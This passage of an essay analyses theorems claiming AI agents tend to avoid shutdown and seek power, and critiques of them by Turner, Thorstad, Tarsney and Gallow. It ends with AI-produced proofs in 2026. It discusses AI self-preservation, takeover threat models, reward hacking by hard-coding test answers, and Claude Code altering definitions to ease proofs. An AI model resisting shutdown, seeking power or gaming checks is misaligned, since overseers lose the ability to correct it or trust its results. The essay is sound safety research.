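The goals do lead to different behavior in the second building. Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for shutdown only once, because nothing happens after the agent enters that state. A robot that stays in the workshop collects the workshop's reward at every step. With a discount rate of 0.9, that is worth ten times as much as a single visit. Shutdown is therefore best only when its reward is 100, since the best alternative is then worth $5\times 10=50$. This happens in two of the six orders, so a robot that is equally likely to have learned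 any of the six goals avoids shutdown with probability two-thirds.

Counting shutdown's reward only once affects how often the robot avoids shutdown. If the three rewards were 10, 5 and 1, the robot would avoid shutdown in all six orders, because even when shutdown gives 10, staying on would give 50. In the 2021 model, where the off state gives its reward at every step forever, shutdown would still be best in the two orders that assign it the 10.

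The general proof uses a swap, as the 2021 proofs did. Take a state $X$ that the agent can reach and keep returning to, and let $V$ be the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted. Suppose that $V$ is greater than 1, that $X$ has a positive reward and that shutdown is optimal. Then shutdown's reward $r_{\text{off}}$ is at least $V r_X$, so it is greater than $r_X$. If we swap the two rewards, going to $X$ is worth at least $V r_{\text{off}}$, while shutdown is worth only $r_X$, and

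$$V r_{\text{off}}>r_{\text{off}}>r_X.$$

The agent now prefers to keep running. If there are $n$ such states, there are $n$ such swaps, each producing a different goal. Ties aside, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. In the robot's case $n$ is 2, so the fraction is at least 2/3. With 99 such states, it would be at least 99%.

More states count when the discount rate is higher. If an agent needs $k$ steps to reach a state where it can stay, that state counts when $\gamma^{k-1}>1-\gamma$. This includes states up to 22 steps away at a discount rate of 0.9, and up to 459 steps away at 0.99.

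All of this assumes that training doesn't affect the rewards of unseen states. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, each state has its own reward, so the reward for being off in the second building is independent of the reward for being off in the first. The company could rehearse shutdown a thousand times in the first building without affecting the result, as long as being off in the second building counts as a different state. But people train neural networks because they expect them to treat similar situations similarly. The theorem is therefore a fair model of situations about which training has taught the agent nothing, but developers will try hard to make sure that shutdown isn't one of them.

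The random choice of goal could also be too optimistic. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues informally that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. A policy with such goals would behave well during training if it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behavior, and the high reward it received would strengthen those goals. This argument assumes that the policy already has misaligned goals and understands that people are watching it. If those conditions hold, $n/(n+1)$ could be an underestimate.

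### Power without rewards

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to make the central claim as general as possible, without modeling training. He replaces MDPs with decision trees, in which an agent passes through a series of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. At each point in the tree, the agent can follow various strategies, each of which produces a lottery, meaning a list of probabilities for the final outcomes. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

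Tarsney's "random agent" maximizes expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a probability distribution. His only requirements for the distribution are that it treat all outcomes alike, not rule out any range of utility functions, and give zero probability to valuing every outcome equally. He calls a ranking of positions weakly instrumentally convergent if, under every such distribution, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower-ranked one. The ranking is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1.

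He then proves how four definitions of "more power" fare.

| The first position gives more power if… | A random agent chooses it over the second… |
|---|---|
| it offers every lottery that the second offers, and others | more often than not |
| it offers every lottery that the second offers, and every small change to each of them | with probability 1 |
| it meets the first condition after a relabeling of outcomes | at least half the time |
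| it meets the second condition after a relabeling of outcomes | more often than not |

The relabeled version of the first condition is weaker because an extra option can be useless to the agents who lack it. Suppose the first position offers a single lottery, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes, and the second offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the first position's lottery into one of the second's, so the second position has one extra lottery. But with or without that extra lottery, an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second chooses the first position, and an agent with the opposite preference chooses the second, so a random agent chooses each position half the time.

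Tarsney thinks these results support some familiar claims about AI. A destroyed agent can do nothing, so only one lottery is open to it. If it survives, it can get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too, so survival gives it more power by the first definition. He admits that this involves some idealization. A language model's owner might react very differently if the model stayed on and sat idle than if it shut down when she asked, and then the surviving model could not get the same lottery by doing nothing.

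Tarsney also proves a limit on what anyone can predict this way. No complete ranking of positions by power can be even weakly convergent, because which position gives an agent more power depends on what its goals are like. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes from one of two positions. In the first, it can veto one outcome, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/3. In the second, it can favor one outcome, which then has a probability of 1/2, while each of the others has 1/6. An agent that is happy with all but one of the outcomes prefers the first position, because the veto guarantees a good result and the second position gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second position, where the chance of that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

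Most real choices open some options and close others, so Tarsney's definitions will often leave them unranked. The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no expected-utility maximizer can do better. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of an AI system with a good chance of nearly complete control than of one that, like a person, is surrounded by many others who can resist it. A language model on a company's servers is currently much closer to the second case.

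He says his claim that power is convergent contains a "non-trivial grain of truth", and he is careful not to overstate it. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. Power in his sense also doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. If friends ordering a pizza would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. He expects power to become at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the conditions for future work.

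### What formal claims are good for

In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner argued that researchers can't study the risk of human extinction by trial and error and so have to analyze it in advance. That is a reason to think carefully about agents that nobody has built yet, though people can do so without proving theorems. Krakovna defended the theorems in a 2023 exchange with Turner, arguing that people can tell when a formal claim is wrong, so formal work can make their thinking more precise even if its assumptions may not apply. When someone explains a network's behavior by its "motivations" without defining the word, it is hard to know which observations would count against the explanation.

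Her own theorem with Kramar is a good example, because its definitions are exact enough to show that it needs one more assumption. Suppose the hall in the robot's first building has a third door, which leads to the workshop and which the robot never opened in training. If the workshop has a reward of 100, the robot would have done better to go there than to the depot. It went to the depot, so the two orders that give the workshop 100 are no longer training-compatible. Of the four orders that remain, two favor shutdown and two favor carrying on. The robot therefore avoids shutdown with a probability of one-half, although the example meets all of the theorem's stated assumptions and the probability should be at least two-thirds.

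Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't get from the new state back to the training states. A simple repair to their theorem is to assume also that the agent couldn't have gone from the training states to the unseen ones. This restricts the theorem further, since a real agent in training usually has many actions it never tries.

Their list of assumptions is also useful, because it gives anyone who doubts the conclusion a place to start. A developer can at least ask whether a new situation resembles anything in training. The assumption that the goal is chosen at random is much harder to test. Each training run produces one network, and a test would need many networks that behaved alike in training, plus a way to count how they behaved afterwards. Turner replied to Krakovna that experiments on trained networks are already evidence against the idea that the networks learn goals of this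 kind.

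## The case that the theorems mislead about trained networks

Turner used to be much more hopeful about his theorems. A year after he first posted about them, he wrote in *2019 Review Rewrite* that he was still excited about the work, which he thought helped explain formally why alignment is difficult. In May 2023 he added a note to the post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He considered its technical claims correct but called it "practically irrelevant to alignment" and its picture of reward "cripplingly unrealistic". In his exchange with Krakovna the same year, he said he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on power-seeking and sometimes fantasized about retracting one or both papers.

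He had found no mistake in the proofs. He had changed his mind about what reward does to a network during training.

### What reward does to a network

Suppose a network controls a cleaning robot that can put trash in the bin or leave it on the floor. For simplicity, let a single weight $\theta$ determine the probability that the robot bins the trash, $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and suppose this probability starts at 10%. The robot bins the trash and receives a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, the REINFORCE formula adds 0.9 to the weight, which raises the probability to 21%. A reward of 2 would add 1.8 and raise the probability to 40%. A reward of 1 with a step size of 2 would have the same effect, because the formula multiplies the reward by the step size. Reward therefore works like an extra step size for one experience, and nobody could tell from the resulting weight whether the reward or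 the step size had been doubled.

Suppose the robot's environment also contains a button, and the reward function gives a million for pressing it. If the robot never presses the button during training, that reward never enters an update, so training produces exactly the same weights as if the button gave nothing. An optimal policy for this reward function would press the button, but there is no particular reason to expect the trained network to do so.

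Theorems that guarantee a reinforcement learning algorithm will find an optimal policy require the algorithm to take every state and action into account. Value iteration does this by keeping a table with an estimate of every state's value and passing a large reward in a distant state back through its neighbors until every estimate reflects it. Algorithms that learn by trial have to keep trying every action in every state. In his 2022 essay on reward, Turner pointed out that a real system that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so nobody trains one that way.

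Turner concluded that networks trained with policy gradients probably won't come to care mainly about reward itself, and that the reward function doesn't express how good they consider each outcome. The second conclusion is a problem for the power-seeking theorems, which treat every permutation of a reward function as a goal that an agent might have.

Training selects for networks that score well, but Turner argued that such networks need not aim at the score, because training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies the score. If the robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a bin, and the bin is the only red object in the building, then training equally favors seeking reward, bins and red objects. He added that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing animals that care mainly about doing so.

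A network can still end up seeking reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* includes the objection that Turner's thesis fails even for policy gradients, because of meta-learning, in which a network learns a procedure for learning. Suppose a network receives its recent rewards as input and trains on thousands of games, each with two levers that give reward at different unknown rates. It will score well if it tries both levers and stays with the better one. Training can produce a network that does this, and it will then seek reward in each new game without any change to its weights.

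Turner has also become less confident about language models. In 2022 he argued that a network would rarely think about reward early in training, so there would be no such thoughts to reinforce. By 2025 he had realized that a language model learns the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks it more likely that a model will pursue reward for its own sake, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce such a model. He distinguishes this from the common failure in which a model hard-codes the answers to a programming test, which is an unintended way to score well that the model may use whether or not it cares about the score.

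Turner's argument shows that a trained network can't be expected to follow the optimal policy for the reward function it was trained on. It leaves open whether a network might acquire some other goal and pursue it competently. Years earlier, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had told Turner that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. Turner later called his disagreement with Ngo a serious error, but he still found the theorems interesting for what they imply about utility functions inside an agent that plans. Ngo still took power-seeking seriously. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann trace the danger to misaligned goals that networks could learn and represent internally.

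The objection is much weaker against retargetability, as Turner indicated in his note when he said that the follow-up paper treated reward more realistically. Retargetability requires only that changing the reward function would change what the network learns to do, though the example of the robot with the button shows how even this requirement can fail.

### The exchange over training-compatible goals

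Krakovna and Kramar assumed that a network acquires a goal drawn uniformly from all the reward functions that fit its behavior in training, not that it pursues the training reward itself. Turner thought their assumption was improbable too. He saw no good reason to expect a network to contain a function that it maximizes, and he thought the assumption predicted behavior badly.

Suppose the delivery robot from Krakovna and Kramar's setting moves through a series of new buildings, each with ten rooms, one of which looks like the depot where it used to deliver. If the robot's goal assigns independent random rewards to unseen rooms, it will prefer the look-alike room one time in ten, and the chance that it does so in five buildings in a row is one in 100,000. Yet networks often behave in new places roughly as they did in old ones. Turner's own example was a maze-solving network that kept heading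 for the cheese and for the corner where the cheese used to be. He had predicted something close to this by asking which behaviors training had reinforced.

Another researcher objected that a policy can be optimal for a reward function without containing anything that represents that function. Turner agreed that one can nearly always find such a function after watching the behavior, but he wanted an assumption that would have predicted it beforehand. He argued that "it's better to be informal and right than to be formal and wrong", expecting the objection that his own account was informal.

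Krakovna agreed that real networks might not learn goals from the training-compatible set, that the set doesn't predict how a network will generalize, and that reward functions aren't the best way to describe goals. She had meant the result for standard reinforcement learning, not for language models. Her main reply was that power-seeking can be predictable even when the goal isn't. If a network learns motivations related to what training rewarded, she would still expect it to seek power to some extent, because power helps with many of the things that training rewards.

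Turner conceded that he had confused two claims. He accepted that power-seeking is predictable if Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions hold, but still denied that they are likely to hold. He also accepted that their result doesn't cover language models whose developers add the usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Krakovna's reply is plausible, but it's a different argument from her theorem. The theorem gets its fraction by permuting the rewards of unseen states, and motivations that carry over from training can't be permuted so freely. If the delivery robot has learned to favor rooms that look like a depot, it may avoid shutdown every time instead of two-thirds of the time, because being off never resembles being in such a room. If it has also learned to stop whenever someone asks, it may stop every time. Both predictions depend on what training reinforced, not on the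 number of unseen states.

### From staying on to taking over

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems would give little support to fears of AI takeover even if Turner is wrong about networks and a trained network does pursue a fixed goal perfectly. Those fears require what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue some things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

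Even if power would help with most goals, an agent will seek it only if it wants power more than it values what it would have to sacrifice to get it. Thorstad observes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

Thorstad's first objection, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown rather than disempowering humanity. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't simply switch off a system that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try to take over in the first place. An AI could keep itself running without disempowering people in any of the three senses Thorstad borrows from the philosopher Adam Bales: holding illegitimate power over them, taking away their ability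 to build flourishing lives, or taking away their influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

The best reply is that resistance to shutdown would be serious even without a takeover, because developers rely on being able to stop a system when their other safeguards fail. The reply is a good one in the case of the woman with the language model, who only asked whether it would interfere when she tried to stop it, but it doesn't close the gap that Thorstad describes.

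Tarsney's framework partly answers how far an agent would go to gain power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* points out that an agent that benefits from a more powerful position will also accept some risk to reach it. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.6 where it is and 0.8 in a more powerful position, but trying to move might lead to an outcome worth 0. It will try whenever the chance of that outcome is below one in four. But this threshold depends on the agent's utilities, which Tarsney deliberately leaves open. An agent that gives a very low utility to every outcome in which people lose control won't seek power at their expense.

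Retargetability doesn't help here, because it also concerns which set of outcomes an agent reaches, regardless of how those outcomes affect other people. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that different reward functions would train advanced agents to have different internal goals, and that most of these goals would lead the agents to seek power. Thorstad replies that this claim goes well beyond what they proved and needs its own detailed argument.

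### Counting sheep

Thorstad's next objection concerns the count. Suppose designers replace the single off state with a network of states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely between them but can never leave, and in each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep.

In the fork, a patient agent chose between being off, A and B, and being off was best in a third of the orders. If Dreamland has $m$ states, the agent can stay in any of them for as long as it likes, and all the rewards are different, then the best lasting outcome is in Dreamland in $m/(m+2)$ of the orders.

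| States in Dreamland | Orders in which the agent settles there |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 4/5 |
| 98 | 49/50 |

The reasoning that implied most goals favor staying on now implies that most goals favor retiring to Dreamland to count sheep. Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If Turner and colleagues accept the conclusion, then designers can remove the danger that Turner and colleagues identified by telling agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would realize that Dreamland's states are much the same and value them alike, then they have given up counting states, so they can't infer much from shutdown being only one state.

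The reply that agents would see through Dreamland is surely right about most goals that people would give a machine. Suppose A and B are warehouses and the agent wants to deliver parcels. It delivers none in Dreamland, whichever sheep it is counting. If we count only goals that give every state in Dreamland the same reward, then Dreamland is best in a third of the orders again, however large it is. (Thorstad himself has considerable sympathy for this reply.)

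But this restores the original result by deciding which states a realistic goal would distinguish, and the theorem doesn't specify how to make that decision. Someone else could decide that the two warehouses are also much the same, which would leave only two distinct outcomes, and the agent would then prefer Dreamland half the time. Dreamland probably wouldn't work as a safety measure, but the example shows that the fraction depends on how the modeler divides the world into states.

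Retargetability strengthens this objection, because the larger majorities it gives go to whichever side has more states. Dreamland's eight states contain four separate copies of the pair A and B, so Turner and Tadepalli's theorem implies that at least four times as many permutations favor Dreamland as favor carrying on.

### Goals the agent might have had

Thorstad illustrates what he calls the motivational inertness of permutations with an agent that can shut down or enter one of two rooms, neither of which it can leave. Each room has an entrance and two inner states, which the agent can move between. It can stay in either inner state of the right-hand room but in only one of those on the left. The agent values shutdown at 3, the inner states on the left at 2 each, those on the right at 1 each, and the starting point and entrances at 0, so it shuts down.

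If we reassign these values in every possible way, a patient agent strictly prefers to carry on in 72% of cases, strictly prefers to shut down in 19%, and is indifferent in the rest. But the agent in the example still shuts down, because it maximizes its own values. The agents in the 72% have other values, and they matter only if the designers might easily have produced one of them instead.

Thorstad doubts that counting permutations of an agent's values shows how likely it is to disempower people. He assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he avoided becoming one by mere luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the list raises the share of permutations that favor a crime from half to three-quarters, but nobody would conclude that he has become more dangerous. He thinks a superintelligent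 agent with a reasonable capacity to learn values, trained on reasonably good data, would likewise have something more than luck keeping it from disempowering people.

The best answer to this is that designers don't know which goal training has selected. The permutations then represent the designers' uncertainty, so it doesn't matter that the agent never thinks about values it might have had. This fairly describes the woman's position, since she can't simply look up her model's values, and Thorstad accepts that misaligned goals can be hard to detect.

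However, someone can be uncertain about a goal without giving every permutation the same probability. Suppose the woman is 99% confident that training has made her model willing to shut down, and assigns the remaining 1% equally across all permutations of the values in the example. The probability that it strictly prefers to carry on is then about 0.7%. She might reasonably worry about that if the model controlled something important. But the theorem doesn't determine whether the remainder should be 1% or 50%, which affects the answer far more than the 72% does.

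Thorstad's reasons for confidence in training are open to question too. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognize a terrible plan when someone describes it, but Thorstad's 2024 paper distinguishes between understanding that something is wrong and being motivated to avoid it. Shutdown tests on language models are better evidence about motivation than this exchange.

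Retargetability partly answers the charge of inertness, because if training is retargetable, the permutations describe networks that someone could build. But companies don't choose reward functions by permuting them at random. Thorstad calls this problem designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the system, while anyone assessing the risk wants to know what will happen given the choices those people make. Turner and Tadepalli's results are neutral in the same way, so they leave this objection unanswered.

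Thorstad also objects that theorists imagine an agent intelligent enough to overpower humanity that still doesn't understand why it shouldn't. He thinks simple reinforcement learning is a poor model of such a mind, since it captures only part of how people think. This is a weaker objection to the theorems than the others, because an MDP describes what an agent does without limiting how cleverly it decides what to do, and retargetability covers many decision procedures besides optimal ones.

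The objection is stronger against the kind of goal the theorems assume. A reward that depends only on the current state can't penalize an agent for breaking a promise unless the state includes a record of the promise. One can add such records, but a complete record of the agent's actions produces the tree from the dispute over scope, in which every state has the same POWER under independent random rewards. Making the states detailed enough to express moral reasons can therefore remove the tendency the theorems were supposed to establish.

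### Random desires without a bias toward power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow concludes that even an agent with random goals may have only a weak tendency to seek power. The paper examines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superintelligent agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, including survival and resources. Gallow doubts that a trained system's desires would be random, since training for a task seems more likely to produce a desire to do that task than some arbitrary other desire, but he assumes randomness to see what follows.

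He imagines an agent called Sia who maximizes expected utility, and he represents her desires by assigning a number to each way the world could turn out. He assumes that we expect the same number for every outcome, that our uncertainty is symmetric around that number, and that learning how much she likes one outcome tells us nothing about how much she likes another. He also assumes that different acts never lead to exactly the same outcome, because Sia might care about how she got there.

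In a single choice between two acts, each is then equally likely to be the better one, even if one of them makes Sia richer or keeps her alive. With $n$ acts, each has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of being chosen, or at least 25% for three acts. Roughly, this is because an act beats each rival half the time, and beating one rival makes it more likely to beat the others.

When Sia has at least three acts to choose from, she is more likely to choose some than others. Suppose one act has a certain outcome, another has an even chance of two outcomes, and the third has an even chance of four. If our uncertainty about each of her desires follows the same normal distribution, she chooses these acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%, which match the figures in Gallow's illustration. An average of four independent numbers is usually closer to the middle than a single number, so the certain act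 is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst.

Sia is biased toward acts that leave less to chance. Gallow notes that this doesn't clearly favor survival, because a powerful and disruptive agent might make the future less predictable by staying alive.

He also finds a bias toward acts that give Sia more choices later, which agrees with Turner and colleagues' result for the fork. If she makes a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she chooses between off, A and B. When all three have certain outcomes, each is best a third of the time, so she carries on with probability two-thirds. But the two biases can work against each other. If off has a certain outcome while A and B could each lead to any of four equally likely outcomes, the probability that she carries on falls to 60%. It approaches one-half as A and B become less predictable, so the bias toward having more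 choices can be small.

Having more choices also isn't the same as having power over people. Gallow points out that more options take more effort to consider and may cause resentment. Thorstad cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options, by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. Some of Bostrom's defenders reply that taking power would have only slight drawbacks for a superintelligent agent, so it would have no reason not to. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes knowledge of desires that are supposed to be unknown.

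Tarsney's results are more favorable to some of the means on Bostrom's list. Gallow thinks that improving Sia's own mind might leave more to chance, because she can't know what she would choose afterwards. Tarsney considers an agent that can get information without giving anything up, by gathering evidence or by learning to extract more from the evidence it has. The agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway, so under some idealizing assumptions its set of available lotteries can't shrink. Gallow treats the improvement as a single act with an uncertain result, whereas Tarsney treats it as a position from which the agent will choose again. Which description fits a real system depends on whether the system can anticipate and control what it will do after the change.

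Gallow finds a bias for only one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of an agent's own desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning it never involves failing to take the means to a goal the agent has.

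The weakest part of Gallow's argument is the assumption that Sia's desires for different outcomes are independent. Agents with realistic goals tend to value similar outcomes similarly. If the four possible outcomes of A are all equally good for Sia, and so are the four possible outcomes of B, the uncertainty no longer matters and she carries on two-thirds of the time again. If she also values A and B alike, the probability that she carries on falls to one-half. Tarsney doesn't require independence, but he requires the distribution over utility functions to treat all outcomes symmetrically, so he can't represent some outcomes as more alike than others. To use either result to predict what a network will do, we would first have to find out which outcomes the network treats as similar.

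## The view that cheap proofs leave the assumptions as the scarce work

By late 2026, AI systems could cheaply prove, without examining a network, what would follow if it treated certain outcomes as similar. Someone still has to examine the network to find out which outcomes it does treat as similar. This has led to the view that the scarce work in alignment theory is now showing that a theorem's assumptions are true of a real system.

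### What AI could prove by late 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that he made with the company's model Claude. The original hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no human-readable paper. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of definitions and theorems, confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

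Two weeks after that, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated December 4. The conjecture was that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is the same as the ordinary sphere for the purposes of calculus. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, explains that OpenAI gave two proofs by different routes and that only one has a Lean version so far. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, while the papers assert that there are infinitely many.

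Alpöge guided Claude for months to get his proof, but many other AI proofs take little labor or money. Torres mentions 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* (2026) reports that in August an OpenAI model improved a bound on the density of sphere packings that had stood since 1978. Companies announce their successes more readily than their failures, but the First Proof project runs a controlled test, giving AI systems research problems whose solutions have never appeared online. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Tao (2026) reports that referees passed at least one AI solution to seven of the ten problems in the project's second batch, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Those systems used models that were already public in May.

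Tao expects mathematics to move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", with the delays moving to later stages. Someone has to check the proofs, explain them, persuade other mathematicians to absorb them and eventually work them into textbooks. The woman with the language model also has to compare the theorem with a physical system, a stage that pure mathematics doesn't need.

### The argument and its premises

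Applied to alignment theory, the argument is:

1. A proof establishes that a theorem's assumptions imply its conclusion.
2. The conclusion tells us about a trained network only if the assumptions are true of that network.
3. Searching for proofs does not test whether the assumptions are true of it.
4. So cheaper proofs leave the deciding step where it was.

The claim about what a proof establishes is correct, provided that the formal statement means what people think it means. Before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any such proof. Does the statement written in Lean mean what mathematicians mean by the conjecture? Does the code compile? Is the theorem that it proves really the stated one? And does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step? Software can largely answer the last three, but *Towards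 Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) says that in general only human experts can judge the first.

That was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, which has a short statement that number theorists know well. The power-seeking theorems rest on about twenty definitions, and one of them gives "most" a meaning that allows an even split. A proof system could also make the mismatch worse. In the Manifund funding proposal *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a mathematician reports that Claude Code occasionally changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. Replacing "more permutations" with "at least as many" would be enough to make the power-seeking theorems easier to prove. The proposed safeguard is that people write the definitions and statements by hand, and a program checks that the AI has proved exactly those statements.

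The view is also right that a theorem's relevance depends on its assumptions, but the assumptions don't have to be exactly true. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion can break down, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* described the equations as "fatally flawed". Engineers can still use the equations because they know from long experience where the equations describe real air and water well.

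A similar tolerance is possible for agents. Take the agent in the fork that sometimes gets the outcome it didn't want, and let $\epsilon$, which is at most one-half, be the probability that it does. With uniformly random rewards, the probability that carrying on is best is

$$\frac{2-\epsilon}{3}.$$

It falls smoothly from two-thirds, when the agent never slips, to one-half, when it has no control. The exact symmetry that the 2021 theorems require fails for any $\epsilon$ above zero, but at $\epsilon=0.01$ the answer has hardly changed. A proof system could produce many formulas like this one, but somebody would still have to find out what $\epsilon$ is.

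*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) shows how easy it is to overlook that step. It presents a Lean proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a foundation for AI alignment with "machine-checked guarantees". Its code defines an AI system with aligned preferences as one that, among other things, respects clear human preferences and avoids catastrophic outcomes. Lean can check what follows for any system that fits this definition, but not whether the woman's model fits it. Getting a model to fit it is most of the alignment problem.

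The claim that proof search doesn't test assumptions needs more qualification, because a trained network is also a mathematical object. Its weights are known numbers, so one could in principle prove a statement about its outputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ prompts of ten tokens, which is far too many to try, but a proof doesn't have to try them one at a time.

Levine describes small networks for which this is realistic. Researchers trained them to multiply elements of a finite group, then examined the weights and found that the networks used an algorithm from representation theory, a branch of algebra. There is a proof that the algorithm gives correct answers, but the evidence that training produces it is empirical. For a related class of networks, however, mathematicians have proved that if shifting the input by a group element never changes the output, the weights must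 have a structure of this kind. One can check by calculation whether a network meets that condition.

A more ambitious example concerns training itself. A large network has an enormous number of weight settings that fit its training data, and singular learning theory predicts which of these an idealized Bayesian learner would favor. Developers use gradient descent, which isn't Bayesian, so the theory's assumption doesn't hold for the networks they train. But both procedures have exact definitions, so whether they favor the same solutions is a mathematical question, at least for simple networks. Levine includes a version of it in his list of open problems. If proofs became easy to produce, they could directly narrow this gap between theory and practice.

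They would help much less with the assumptions behind the shutdown theorem. To prove that the woman's model has a fixed goal, someone would first have to define what it means for a set of weights to contain one. In Levine's view, mathematicians have yet to supply a definition of goals that people could use to measure an AI system. No proof about the weights alone could establish how her company's staff and servers will respond to the model's actions.

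So the argument's conclusion is a little too strong. A proof can't show that an assumption holds for trained networks, but it can let researchers replace that assumption with one that is easier to check. Turner and Tadepalli did this by hand when they replaced optimality, which trained networks don't have, with retargetability, which researchers could test in a simulator. Levine gives another example from interpretability, the attempt to read what a network represents. Researchers use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break a network's internal activity into separate concepts. Classical theorems guarantee that this problem has one right answer if only a few concepts are active at once and their combinations are varied enough. In real networks concepts tend to occur together, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and Levine lists as an open problem when the concepts can still be recovered. Someone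 had to look at networks to discover which assumption was false, but finding a theorem with a more realistic assumption is a task for proof.

### A day's work on the shutdown theorem

A proof system with a day to spend on the shutdown theorem could probably clear up much of what Turner and colleagues left open.

| Task | What it could settle | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the requirement of complete patience | How high the discount rate has to be in a given environment | Whether the model discounts events in the world at any fixed rate |
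| Allow outcomes that are only almost similar | How fast the majority shrinks as the symmetry gets worse | How reliably the model's actions have their intended effects |
| Search for counterexamples | Which environments break the informal summary | Which environment describes the model's situation |
| Extend the result to partial observability | How much an agent must be able to tell about its options | What the model can tell about what happens if it keeps running |

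Counterexamples would be the easiest to find by machine. There are $31^5$ ways, or about 29 million, to draw arrows between five labeled states so that each state leads somewhere. A program could check each one against all 120 permutations of a reward function, and it would have found the critic's street of five states. A system that tried to write Krakovna and Kramar's proof in Lean should also have got stuck at the missing assumption about doors that the robot never opened in training.

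Partial observability takes more thought, because the simplest extension fails. In one counterexample, the off state, A and B have rewards of 10, 9 and 1 in some order, and the doors to A and B are unmarked. A patient agent that can tell the doors apart carries on in four of the six orders. If it has to guess, carrying on is worth the average of the two rewards behind the doors. When being off is worth 9, that average is only 5.5, so the agent shuts down in those two orders as well as in the two where being off is worth 10, making four of the six.

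If the agent picks the better door with probability $p$, carrying on beats a shutdown worth 9 when

$$10p+(1-p)>9,$$

which means that $p$ must be greater than 8/9. With these rewards, then, the agent has to be right about the doors more than eight times in nine before the original majority returns. The threshold differs for other rewards, and a proof system could work out the general rule.

None of this would show whether the woman's model can predict what will happen if it stays on, or whether it compares outcomes in this way at all. *The Veto Variable* calls it an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as a cost, and nothing in the table's middle column would answer it.

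Theorists have already weakened some of the conditions by hand. The results in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* cover many more situations than the 2021 theorems, but the random goals they assume are no more like a trained system's goals than those in the earlier theorems.

Better theorems could answer part of Thorstad's criticism. Someone could add other agents to the environment and use a proof system to work out when an optimal policy would leave those agents worse off. But the result would depend on which goals the optimizing agent might have, so his point about designers would apply here too.

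### The case that cheap proofs favor safety

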